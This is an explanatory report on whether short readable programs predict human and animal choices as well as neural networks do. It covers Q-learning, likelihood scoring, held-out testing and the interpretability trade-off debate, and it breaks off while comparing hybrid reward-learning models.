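# Interpretable and black-box models of behaviour: can short programs predict as well on held-out data?

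## What is a model of behaviour, and how are its predictions scored?

Computational modelling of behaviour, a part of psychology and neuroscience, uses equations or computer code to describe how people and animals choose. A researcher can write a short model from theory, with a few adjustable numbers that each have a meaning, or train a neural network on a large record of choices. The network usually predicts better but is harder to understand. Since 2025, several groups have had language models write short programs that predict about as well as the networks on some datasets. How much we can learn about minds from this result depends partly on how researchers score predictions.

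*Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment with several hundred people. On each trial, a person presses one of four keys and receives between 1 and 100 points. The number of points each key gives drifts over time, independently of the other keys, so a key that gave 80 points early on may give 30 later, and a person can find out only by pressing it. A block lasts 150 trials. Psychologists call this a bandit task, after the slot machine.

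Before every trial, a model of behaviour here takes the keys the person has pressed so far and the points that followed, and outputs four probabilities, one per key, that add up to one. Eckstein and colleagues trained their models to reproduce what people did, including their mistakes, so a model doesn't need to be good at earning points. A model that always predicted the best key would do poorly, because people often miss it.

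### Q-learning, worked by hand

The simplest serious handcrafted model (one whose equations a researcher wrote from theory) is Q-learning. It stores one number per key, the value $Q$, which stands for the reward the person expects from that key. After each press, only the value of the pressed key changes:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $r - Q$ is the prediction error, the gap between what the person got and what they expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the value closes. A second equation, the softmax rule, turns the four values into choice probabilities:

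$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

The parameter $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, controls how random the choices are (Wilson and Collins, 2019, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*). At $\beta = 0$, all keys are equally likely to be chosen, whatever their values. When $\beta$ is large, the key with the highest value is chosen nearly every time.

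Suppose $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 10$, the points are divided by 100, and every value starts at 0.5. On trial 1 the four values are equal, so each key gets probability 0.25. The person presses key 2 and receives 80 points, so that key's value becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.62.

On trial 2 the softmax rule gives key 2 a weight of $e^{6.2}$, about 493, and each other key $e^{5}$, about 148. Key 2 therefore gets probability 493/938, or 0.53, and the others 0.16 each. The person presses key 2 again and receives 30 points, so its value falls to 0.62 + 0.4 × (0.30 − 0.62) = 0.49. On trial 3, key 2 has a probability of 0.24, slightly lower than each of the other three. The bad result slightly outweighs the good one because more recent results count for more.

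The whole model has two parameters. Researchers have added many features to it, such as values that fade when a key goes unpressed, or a tendency to repeat the last key regardless of reward. The best handcrafted model that Eckstein and colleagues found has six parameters.

### Other ways to fill the same slot

Anything that turns past choices and rewards into probabilities for the next choice can stand in for those two equations. A program model does it in readable computer code with a few fitted parameters. Q-learning is already one:

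```python
def model(params, choice, reward, values):
    alpha, beta = params
    values[choice] += alpha * (reward - values[choice])
    weights = exp(beta * values)
    return weights / sum(weights), values
```

Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, had a language model write and rewrite functions of this kind, keeping those that predicted well. Each function takes the parameters, the latest choice and reward, and a block of memory, and returns choice probabilities and the updated memory. The researchers fixed these inputs and outputs but left most of the rest open, including how many things to remember and what each parameter does.

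A recurrent neural network (RNN) also carries a memory from trial to trial, but training sets the rule that updates it. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) distinguishes dynamical variables, which change from trial to trial and summarize the past, from parameters, which stay fixed and determine how the variables change. The Q-learner above has four dynamical variables (the values) and two parameters. The paper's tiny networks have one or two dynamical variables and some 40 to 80 parameters, none of which has a name like "learning rate". Larger RNNs are the usual black-box models for sequences of choices. Their fitted parameters do not show how they arrive at a prediction.

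A language model can also serve as a model of behaviour if the experiment is written out as text and the model predicts the person's response. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes one such model, Centaur, as the open model Llama-3.1-70B trained further on 10.7 million choices from over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Language models predict text in fragments called tokens, and a response may span several. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) therefore adds up the scores of all the tokens in a response. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, Binz and Schulz (2026) instead give every response button its own token.

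### Scoring a prediction

All these models output probabilities, so the same score can be used for all of them. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the probability the model gave to the person's choice on each trial, and is minus the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every choice the person made would score zero.

If a model gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 to three observed choices, the negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 0.11, which add up to an NLL of 1.02. Using logarithms is mostly a convenience. The likelihood is the product 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and Wilson and Collins note that over a long experiment the product gets so small that a computer may round it to zero.

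An NLL grows with the number of trials, so it is hard to compare across datasets of different sizes. Normalized likelihood corrects for this. It equals $e^{-\text{NLL}/n}$, where $n$ is the number of choices. In the example it is $e^{-1.02/3} = 0.71$, the geometric mean of the three probabilities. Higher is better, and guessing at random among four keys scores 0.25.

Both scores heavily penalize confident errors. If the third probability changes from 0.9 to 0.01, the NLL rises to 5.52 and the normalized likelihood falls to 0.16, which is worse than guessing, even though the other two forecasts are unchanged. Accuracy is the share of trials on which the person picked the option the model rated most likely. It does not depend on the model's confidence, so a top option given a probability of 0.51 counts the same as one given 0.99. *Using deep learning to predict human decisions* (Fintz, Osadchy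 and Hertz, 2022) compares models by accuracy, so its results cannot be compared directly with normalized likelihoods from other papers.

Some papers instead report how much a model improves on a simple baseline. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) uses McFadden's pseudo-R², which is one minus the ratio of the model's NLL to the baseline's. The paper's baseline gives the right-hand option the same probability on every trial, equal to the proportion of all trials on which people chose it.

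### Why the test choices have to be new

Wilson and Collins imagine a model with one parameter per choice, each set to the choice the person made. This model fits the data perfectly but cannot predict any new choices. Real models overfit less severely, but any sufficiently flexible model will fit chance patterns in its data. Researchers therefore fit the model to some of the choices and score it only on the rest. They can split the data by trial, session or person, and the split determines which kind of generalisation they test.

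Ji-An and colleagues split the data by trial when they modelled people, because each person had completed only one block. In a four-armed bandit task, they randomly picked 110 trials for fitting, 20 for tuning and 20 for testing. People learn as they go, so if the block were cut into consecutive stretches, the last might not resemble the first. Held-out choices still enter the model as part of the history for later trials, but the model is never trained to predict them, and the researchers checked on artificial data that no information about them leaked into training. This kind of split tests whether a model can fill gaps in the behaviour of someone it was fitted to, within a single sitting.

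Splitting by session is a stricter test. Kasenberg and colleagues fitted each subject's parameters on the even-numbered sessions and scored them on the odd-numbered ones, then swapped the two sets. A good score means that the parameters describe something about the rat or person that lasts from one session to the next.

Splitting the data by participant tests whether a model can predict the behaviour of people it was not trained on. Eckstein and colleagues trained their models on 690 people, used 86 others for tuning and scored the models on a further 86. Every participant and block had its own payoff schedule, so the test data contained new schedules as well as new people. Fintz and colleagues also split their 965 participants this way, but they used only three payoff schedules, so the schedules in their test data had most likely appeared in training too.

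The two kinds of split can be nested. Kasenberg and colleagues gave the language model data from only half of the subjects and evaluated the finished programs on the other half. For each of those unseen subjects, they still fitted the program's parameters on some sessions and scored it on the rest.

Tuning a network means deciding how heavily to penalize large weights, when to stop training and which random starting point to keep. If researchers use the test choices to make these decisions, they have trained on the test data, even if unintentionally. Nested cross-validation prevents this. For their animal data, Ji-An and colleagues split each animal's data into ten parts and set one aside for testing. They trained on eight of the remaining parts and used the ninth to compare settings, rotating until each of the nine had been used for comparison. They then scored the best resulting model once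 on the part they had set aside. They repeated the whole procedure with each of the ten parts as the test and averaged the scores.

### Why not just count parameters?

Modellers have long used an alternative that takes less computation, which is to score the model on the data it was fitted to and penalise it for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both work this way. BIC is $-2\log L + k\log T$, where $L$ is the likelihood, $k$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of trials, and the model with the lowest value is preferred.

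With 1,000 trials, BIC adds a penalty of 6.9 points per parameter, which comes to 14 for a two-parameter Q-learner and 553 for an 80-parameter RNN. To match the Q-learner's BIC, the RNN would have to lower the NLL by about 0.27 per trial, a large improvement when random guessing between two options gives an NLL of only 0.69 per trial. BIC would therefore favour the Q-learner even if the RNN predicted new choices clearly better.

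The penalty in AIC and BIC is wrong for neural networks because it is based on the number of weights. Many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions, so this number overstates how flexible the network is. Ji-An and colleagues explain that networks are singular models, and that estimating their effective number of parameters requires a quantity that AIC and BIC do not contain. Early stopping makes the count more misleading, since a network stopped after a short training run has as many weights as one trained for weeks. Ji-An and colleagues add that AIC and BIC estimate error on inputs that appeared in the training data, whereas cross-validation measures error on new ones. They assume plenty of data, and BIC remains a reasonable tool for a two-parameter model with a hundred trials per person.

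### One set of parameters, or one per person?

A common fit uses one set of parameters for everybody, while an individual fit gives each subject their own. Fintz and colleagues used common fits, estimating a single learning rate and inverse temperature for their whole population and fitting a single network to it as well. Binz and Schulz produced one of the largest common fits so far, fitting one model called CORE, with 452,608 parameters, to about seven million choices from 137 experiments.

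Fitting a model to each subject separately allows for differences in how fast subjects learn, but it needs a lot of data per subject. Ji-An and colleagues found that their tiny RNNs needed between 500 and 3,000 trials from a subject before they outperformed the handcrafted models. Few human experiments run that long. One compromise is to train a single network on everyone and give it a label for each subject. Both Ji-An and colleagues and *Random Exploration is Random* do a version of this.

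The two sides of a comparison often don't get the same treatment, so this is worth checking. Kasenberg and colleagues trained a separate RNN for each rat and monkey. For humans, who had too few sessions for this, they compared a single RNN trained on pooled data with programs whose parameters were fitted to each person. The RNN could still adapt to a person during a session through its memory, but it started each session without having been tuned to that person.

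### The argument

Close scores on held-out data have come to support a larger conclusion, which goes like this:

1. The program's score is close to the black box's.
2. The black box's score is close to the ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the randomness in people's choices.
3. So the program captures most of what can be explained.

In support of the first premise, Kasenberg and colleagues found that the normalized likelihoods of their best-fitting programs and their RNNs differed by an average of 0.05 percentage points across five datasets. Eckstein and colleagues come close to the premise about the ceiling when they describe their standard RNN as an upper bound on behavioural prediction. Binz and Schulz, whose CORE model predicts held-out choices better than Centaur, conclude that "a small cognitive core accounts for much of human behavior". CORE is not a short program,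 and Binz and Schulz say that its principles are interpretable but its computations are not. They still make the same kind of inference from predictive score to explanation.

The meaning of a model's score depends mostly on the ceiling, the best likelihood per trial that any model could achieve. Wilson and Collins warn that when choices are partly random, the ceiling is below 1 by an unknown amount. In practice, researchers often use the best network's score as the ceiling. Suppose a program scores a normalized likelihood of 0.66 on the four-key task, an RNN scores 0.67, and guessing scores 0.25. If the ceiling is 0.70, the program has covered 91% of the explainable distance from guessing to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.85, it has covered 68%, and the RNN falls nearly as far short as the program does.

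## Must a readable model predict worse than a flexible one?

In that last example the RNN scored slightly higher than the program. With enough data it could hardly do otherwise. Let $F_1$ be a class of readable models, $F_2$ a flexible class that contains it, and $L(f)$ the NLL per choice that a model $f$ would have on an endless supply of new choices. Then

$$\min_{f \in F_2} L(f) \;\le\; \min_{f \in F_1} L(f)$$

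because the best readable model is itself a candidate in the larger class. A large enough RNN can imitate a Q-learner as closely as anyone likes, so the best RNN at least ties with the best Q-learner.

The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, which is zero if the readable class contains the best model. It also applies only to the best member of each class, which researchers never have. They have models fitted to a limited number of observed choices, and a fitted readable model can predict better than a fitted flexible one.

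### Why a smaller class can win on limited data

Apart from the randomness of the choices themselves, a fitted model's predictions have two sources of error, bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain if the researcher could repeat the experiment many times and average the fitted predictions. It usually means that no model in the class of models being fitted has the right shape. Variance is how much the predictions vary from one repetition to the next. The expected squared error from these two sources is the squared bias plus the variance. Narrow classes tend to have more bias and less variance.

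Suppose a person repeats their previous key press with probability 0.55 in five kinds of situation and 0.65 in five others. Model A uses one repeat probability for all ten situations. Model B uses a separate one for each, so it includes A as the special case where all ten are equal. Both estimate their probabilities from observed frequencies, with $n$ trials per situation. A's estimate averages 0.60, which is 0.05 away from the true probability in every situation, so its squared bias is 0.0025. Because A pools all $10n$ trials, its variance is only about $0.024/n$. B's estimates are unbiased, but each uses only $n$ trials and has a variance of about $0.24/n$.

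| Trials per situation | Squared error, model A | Squared error, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0037 | 0.0119 |
| 100 | 0.0027 | 0.0024 |
| 500 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

Although B has the correct structure, it predicts worse until there are about 86 trials per situation, or 860 in all. If the true probabilities were further apart, at 0.50 and 0.70, B would predict better after about 21 trials per situation. Penalising large weights or stopping training early also moves this crossover, because both reduce a flexible model's variance. Neither removes it, which is why even the tiny RNNs of Ji-An and colleagues needed long records from each subject.

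### Prediction and explanation as different aims

Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented the random forest (a black-box method that combines many decision trees), thought that accurate prediction generally required complex models. His 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* contrasted researchers who write down a model of how nature produced the data with researchers who accept any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman preferred the second approach. He called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and perhaps a B for prediction.

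Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) separated explanation from prediction more carefully. A researcher who wants to explain tries to minimise bias, since the model is supposed to represent the real process, while one who wants to predict minimises bias and variance together and may do better with a model known to be wrong. Shmueli listed conditions under which leaving true variables out of a regression improves its predictions, as in Model A above: the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the predictors are strongly correlated, or the sample is small.

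In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* (2017), Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that their own field had focused so heavily on explaining behaviour that many of its theories could barely predict it. They recommended borrowing cross-validation and large samples from machine learning, and expected that more attention to prediction would eventually improve explanations too. The bandit studies in this report follow much of that advice.

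Shmueli's reasoning counts against Breiman's dilemma, since a simpler model can predict better than a more complex one. But if a wrong model can predict best, a short program's good score is not by itself evidence that the program has the right structure.

### The case against a general trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has long argued that the trade-off between readability and accuracy is largely a myth for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or number of past arrests). In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she writes that deep networks and boosted trees often do no better on such data than logistic regression or short lists of rules, once the data is well prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most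 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

Rudin also thinks Breiman compared the wrong models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), she points out that his simple models were linear regressions and trees grown by CART, his own 1984 algorithm. CART picks splits one at a time and never optimises the whole tree, so a good small tree may exist even when CART finds a poor one. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card as simple, including generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up one curve per input. Breiman had heard a version of this objection in 2001, when Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, reported that his readable scorecard slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that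 this was an exception.

Two well-known studies of human outcomes supported Rudin's side. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) examined COMPAS, a commercial score based on up to 137 facts about a defendant, which US courts use to estimate whether that person will be arrested again. On about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was right 65.4% of the time. A logistic regression that used only age and number of previous convictions was right 66.8% of the time, and a more flexible nonlinear classifier with seven inputs was right 65.2% of the time. Rudin's group found a list of three rules, using age, sex and prior offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from the same county. The nonlinear classifier is a better example of a black box than COMPAS, which experts designed by hand and which is opaque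 mainly because it is proprietary.

The other study was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, such as school grades and eviction. On held-out families, the best entries reached an $R^2$ (the share of variation a model predicts) of about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

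These results show that complexity improved prediction very little, but not that the simple models captured most of what could be known. In Broward County about 45% of defendants were arrested again, so a rule that predicts no arrest for anyone is right 55% of the time, and every method compared was within 12 points of that. In the Challenge, simple and complex models performed similarly, and both predicted very little. The outcomes may be mostly chance, or the data may have lacked the variables that matter.

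### Why many good models should include a simple one

Breiman noticed that very different models often reach nearly the same error on the same data. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. He argued that it was a reason not to read a model as a description of nature, since two statisticians could both fit the data well and reach different descriptions. Rudin's group used the effect to argue for simple models.

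Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class whose loss on the training data comes within a small margin $\theta$ of the best one:

$$\hat{R}(F, \theta) = \{ f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \}$$

Let $\hat{L}$ be the training loss and $\hat{f}$ the model that minimises it. The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of models in the whole class whose training loss is close to the minimum, $\hat{L}(\hat{f})$.

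Their first argument treats the simple models as a random draw from the complex class. If a fraction $\rho$ of the complex class is good, the chance that none of $m$ random draws is good is about $(1-\rho)^m$. In a class of 100,000 models of which 1% are good, the chance that none of 526 simple models is good is about $0.99^{526}$, or half a percent. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156 simple models to make the chance that low. Semenova and colleagues admit that the random draw is artificial, since nobody picks readable models that way.

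A second theorem replaces the random draw with two conditions. Models that make similar predictions must have similar losses, and every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. If both hold, the Rashomon set contains several simple models, and a larger set contains more of them. The result depends mostly on the second condition. If every good RNN has a short program close to it, some short program will score well, and the bandit studies test whether one does. Semenova and colleagues suggest checking indirectly by running several standard methods on the data. If they all score about the same, the Rashomon set is probably large and it is worth searching for a readable model in it.

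Rudin also attributes large Rashomon sets to noise in the outcomes. Noise makes models generalise worse, which pushes researchers towards simpler classes, where a larger share of the models are about equally good. Image recognition has little noise of this kind, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and neural networks outperformed simpler models there by a wide margin. Loan defaults and human choices are noisy, so on this account readable models of choice should do well.

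I think the noise argument gets weaker as the data grow, though. With 150 choices from one person, two models that differ by 0.005 in NLL per trial are practically indistinguishable. With millions of choices, as in the data behind CORE, the difference is easy to detect, even though people are just as noisy. Whether the models count as equally good then depends on the margin $\theta$, which a researcher has to choose.

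### Why a simple model may be hard to find

Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024) argue in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* that even if a good readable model exists, finding it can be intractable, including when an accurate black box is easy to train.

They borrow a distinction from machine learning theory between proper learning, where the algorithm must return a model of a prescribed form, and improper learning, where it may return anything that predicts well. Their main example is a person who decides whether to buy a car from a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is electric, white, or cheap. A readable model picks out the attributes that matter and predicts a purchase if the car has at least $b$ of them, that is, if $\sum_i a_i z_i \ge b$, where $z_i$ is 1 if the car has attribute $i$ and 0 otherwise, and each weight $a_i$ must be 0 or 1. Finding such a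 model that fits the data is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of attributes. If the weights may be any real numbers, linear programming quickly finds a perfect fit if one exists. The resulting model predicts well, but you can no longer tell from weights like 0.37 and −1.82 which attributes matter.

A similar result covers length. Deciding whether any classifier below a fixed size can fit a dataset is also NP-hard.

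The argument assumes that P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe. It shows that any fast algorithm will fail on some datasets, but the choices of real people may not be among them. It also fixes the form of the explanation in advance, and Reichman and colleagues note that some forms are computationally easy. For example, fast algorithms exist for two standard models of how people discount delayed rewards. The argument does not imply that a readable model predicts worse, so it is compatible with the Rashomon argument, which is about whether a simple model exists and says little about how to find one.

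The answer depends partly on how well we can search for a good readable model. Rudin's group looks for the rule list that minimises the fraction of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ a new rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. This problem is hard in the worst case, but their algorithm, CORELS, found the best possible rule list for the Broward County data in under a minute and proved it optimal. Exact search like this gets much harder as the number of attributes grows. A laptop could check all of the roughly one million subsets of 20 attributes, but 100 attributes have about $10^{30}$.

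The space of short programs is far too large for a search of that kind, and the language-model search of Kasenberg and colleagues is not guaranteed to find the best program. If a search like theirs finds a program that predicts as well as the RNN, the intractability argument no longer matters for that dataset, but if it finds none, such a program may still exist.

Reichman and colleagues also make a statistical argument. Human decision making is complicated, they say, so any compact theory has some bias, which small samples have hidden from psychologists. Larger datasets reduce variance but not bias, so they expect a trade-off to become unavoidable. The table above shows this pattern from top to bottom. I find this argument more worrying for short programs than the hardness results, because better search wouldn't help.

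### What "interpretable" can mean

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on what counts as readable, and there is no agreed standard. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) has an appendix table of the published definitions. Three senses of "readable" matter most for models of behaviour.

The first is that a reader can simulate the model by hand, as with the Q-learner's three trials in the previous section. Code-complexity scores such as Halstead effort, which counts operators and operands, measure something close to this.

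The second is that each part has a known meaning. A learning rate has one, and so does each curve in an additive model, even when the model has too many curves for anyone to add up in their head. Conversely, a ten-line program may be easy to run on paper but contain a variable that corresponds to nothing in psychology.

The third is that someone explains the black box afterwards, typically by fitting a simpler model to its predictions. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, since otherwise it could replace the original. Her example is a recidivism model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation that mentions race might reproduce the model's predictions well and still be wrong about how the model works.

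### Recent measurements

The newest comparisons use tables with one case per row, and many of their readable models are GAMs. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, using 68,500 model runs to tune and cross-validate them. They found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Leveraging interpretable machine learning in intensive care* reports that using GAMs to predict deaths and length of stay from patients' records lowered predictive performance by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points.

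*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that tested both generalised additive models (GAMs) and neural networks, on 430 datasets in total. The original researchers judged the neural network better on 27% of datasets, the GAM better on 19% and the two equal on 9%, and drew no clear conclusion on the rest. When Doohan and colleagues compared the reported scores, neither kind of model was consistently better. Networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more predictors, as expected from the bias-variance trade-off, but this advantage shrank over the years.

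Most of those networks were tiny, however. Only 35% of the datasets came with enough detail to count the parameters, and the median network among these had 21. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven predictors. A tie with a 21-parameter network is weak evidence about how well a flexible model could predict.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that how well a black-box model predicts can depend heavily on the effort spent on it. The study trained 16 models on 51 datasets, hand-picked from 1,053, and tried up to 200 randomly chosen settings for each model. Averaging predictions across several settings improved some models so much that, without it, the top three would all have ranked below the fourth. A readable model that ties with a carelessly tuned network may therefore lose clearly to the same network after thorough tuning and averaging.

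The average also hides large differences between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1, a classification score with a maximum of 1, on seven datasets. On one, logistic regression scored 0.701 against 0.716 for XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree method. On another, it scored 0.358 against 0.974. A decision tree scored 0.932 on that dataset, so most of the loss came from the linear form rather than from readability. The paper's own model, a neural network with a layer designed to be readable, scored within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven datasets and 0.064 below it on the other.

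The accuracy gap is easier to keep small under a looser definition of "interpretable". *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) starts from TabICL, a large network pretrained on tables, and replaces its last stage so that every prediction is a weighted average of training labels. Accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original. A reader can see how much each training case counted towards a prediction, but could not work out the prediction by hand, because the similarities behind the weights still come from the large network.

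Training a readable model can also be slower. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly look for sparse models take much longer to train, roughly as the hardness results would suggest.

It is unclear how far this applies to sequences of choices. Rudin's claim is about data with meaningful columns, but a bandit record has only key presses and points. The modeller has to invent other columns, such as the value $Q$ of each key, and if these leave out something that people keep track of, careful fitting won't recover it.

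## How far behind neural networks are handcrafted models of choice?

Starting in 2019, researchers measured how much better neural networks predict choices than handcrafted models do in reward learning, gambling and a board game. They then used the networks to find out what the handcrafted models lacked.

### Early comparisons, 2019 to 2023

Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, recorded 34 healthy people, 34 people with depression and 33 with bipolar disorder as they pressed a left or a right key to win snacks. The task had 12 blocks of 40 seconds. In each block, one key paid off on 8 to 25% of presses and the other on 5%. Within each group, the researchers trained an RNN on everyone except one person, tested it on that person's choices, and repeated this for each person. They tested simpler models the same way, including several forms of Q-learning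 and a logistic regression on recent presses and rewards.

The regression came closest to the RNN. The RNN's negative log-probability was lower by 0.07 in the healthy group, 0.11 in the depression group and 0.13 in the bipolar group.

After a reward, healthy and depressed people became less likely to press the same key again. Ordinary Q-learning can't reproduce this with any choice of parameters, because a reward raises the key's value and makes another press more likely. Dezfouli and colleagues wrote a more general Q-learner that could, but the RNN still predicted better. To see why, they fed the trained RNN invented sequences of presses and rewards and watched how its predictions changed. They found a habit, strongest in the bipolar group, of alternating between the keys in runs of equal length, such as two left, two right, two left. The simpler models could produce strict left-right alternation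 to some extent, but not the longer runs.

The RNNs predicted choices better, but this barely improved diagnosis. When the researchers assigned each person to the group whose RNN best predicted that person's choices, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% using the general Q-learner and about 33% by chance.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, turned to risky choice, in which a person picks one of two gambles with known payoffs and probabilities. They collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. (The public dataset has the name choices13k, and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* gives the number as about 13,000.)

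Theories of risky choice build on one another. Expected utility theory values a gamble at $\sum_i u(x_i)\,p_i$, where $x_i$ is a payoff, $p_i$ is its probability and $u$ is a function that converts money into subjective worth. With $u(x) = x^{0.8}$, an even chance of 20 dollars is worth 5.5 and a certain 9 dollars is worth 5.8, so a person tends to take the sure thing even though the gamble pays more on average. Prospect theory also transforms the probabilities, using a function $\pi$, and values the gamble at $\sum_i u(x_i)\,\pi(p_i)$.

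Economists and psychologists have proposed many formulas for $u$ and $\pi$. Peterson's team kept the rest of each theory's equation but used neural networks to learn these curves from data, which estimates how well the best theory of that form could do. On about 1,000 unseen problems, the learned curves predicted better than every published formula for $u$ and $\pi$, though they looked much like the curves theorists had proposed. Expected utility theory with a learned $u$ correctly predicted which gamble most people preferred on 81.4% of problems, and prospect theory with learned curves did so on 82.3%. An unconstrained network given all the information about both gambles reached 84.8%.

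None of 21 other published theories beat prospect theory on these data. The largest single improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the contents of the other, which both classic theories forbid. People therefore seem to judge a payoff partly by what else is on offer, although later work suggests that part of the effect is specific to this dataset.

Peterson and colleagues then built a more readable model around this finding. It has two utility curves and two probability curves, and small networks determine how to mix the curves based on both gambles. If one gamble is worse in every outcome, the model gives it a fixed probability of being chosen. This mixture scored 84.2%, close to the unconstrained network, and needed less data. A reader can inspect the four curves, one of which shows loss aversion. The mixing rule is still a black box, though the highest and lowest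 payoffs and their spread largely predict which utility curve gets more weight.

*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* (Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma, 2023) made a third comparison, on planning in 4-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The data were 10,874,547 games that 1.2 million people played against a computer opponent in a phone app. The handcrafted model rates a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row. It looks ahead along the most promising line of play, discards lines that rate poorly, and ignores some features at random to imitate lapses of attention. It had already been extensively tested and revised in earlier work.

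The researchers trained 25 networks of increasing size and stopped when the test score levelled off. The largest had a negative log-likelihood of 1.87 per move, against 2.17 for the handcrafted model, or a normalized likelihood of 0.15 against 0.11. The network's most likely move matched the person's move 41.7% of the time, compared with 34.9% for the handcrafted model. The network also matched human play almost exactly on summary measures such as how far from the centre people place their pieces, so its lead doesn't come from a few odd positions.

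### Replacing the parts of a Q-learner

A gap between a neural network and a handcrafted model shows that the model's theory lacks something, but not which part is at fault. Eckstein and colleagues identified the faulty part for reward learning by replacing a Q-learner's components with networks, one step at a time. They used 617,871 choices by 862 people on the four-key task.

They began by comparing 48 versions of Q-learning. The winner, which they call Best RL, has six parameters and two modules. The reward module updates the value of the pressed key and then lets all four values fade towards a starting value:

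$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q) + b, \qquad Q \leftarrow (1-f)\,Q + f\,Q_{\text{init}}$$

The constant $b$ gives the Q-learner a flexibility that networks already have, and $f$ sets how fast values fade. The action module ignores rewards and adds a bonus $\varkappa$ to the key pressed last. This bonus can be negative if people tend to switch. The model adds the outputs of the two modules, multiplies the sum by $\beta$ and applies the softmax rule.

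Best RL scored 60.6% on held-out people, and a standard RNN scored 68.3%. These scores are normalized likelihoods, although the paper describes them as percentages of choices predicted correctly. The RNN's negative log-likelihood is lower by about 0.12 per trial, or 18 over a block of 150 trials. The researchers chose Best RL by its score on the test data, which gives it a slight advantage, so this choice can't explain the RNN's lead.

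The gap could arise because the equations have the wrong shape, for instance if people respond to large rewards less than proportionally, or because the modules lack information that people use. To separate these causes, Eckstein and colleagues replaced the equations with small neural networks that had the same inputs and outputs. The new reward network takes the reward and the old value of the pressed key and returns a new value. It can learn any smooth rule relating these numbers, including rules nobody has thought of.

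This hybrid, RL-ANN, scored 60.8%, which is not significantly better than Best RL. The rule it learned was nearly linear when plotted, much like ordinary Q-learning. So the handcrafted equations were about as good as equations with those inputs could be. The limitation was the architecture, meaning what each module receives and what the model carries from one trial to the next.

The next two hybrids relaxed the architecture:

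| Model | How the pressed key gets its new value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best RL | Equation using the reward and the key's old value | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | Network with the same two inputs | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | Network that also receives the values of all four keys | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | Network that receives the reward and its own memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Standard RNN | No separate modules | 68.3% |

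Context-ANN can treat 50 points differently depending on whether the other keys seem to be worth 10 or 90. That closed about 60% of the gap. A similar extension gave the action module access to its previous outputs for all four keys.

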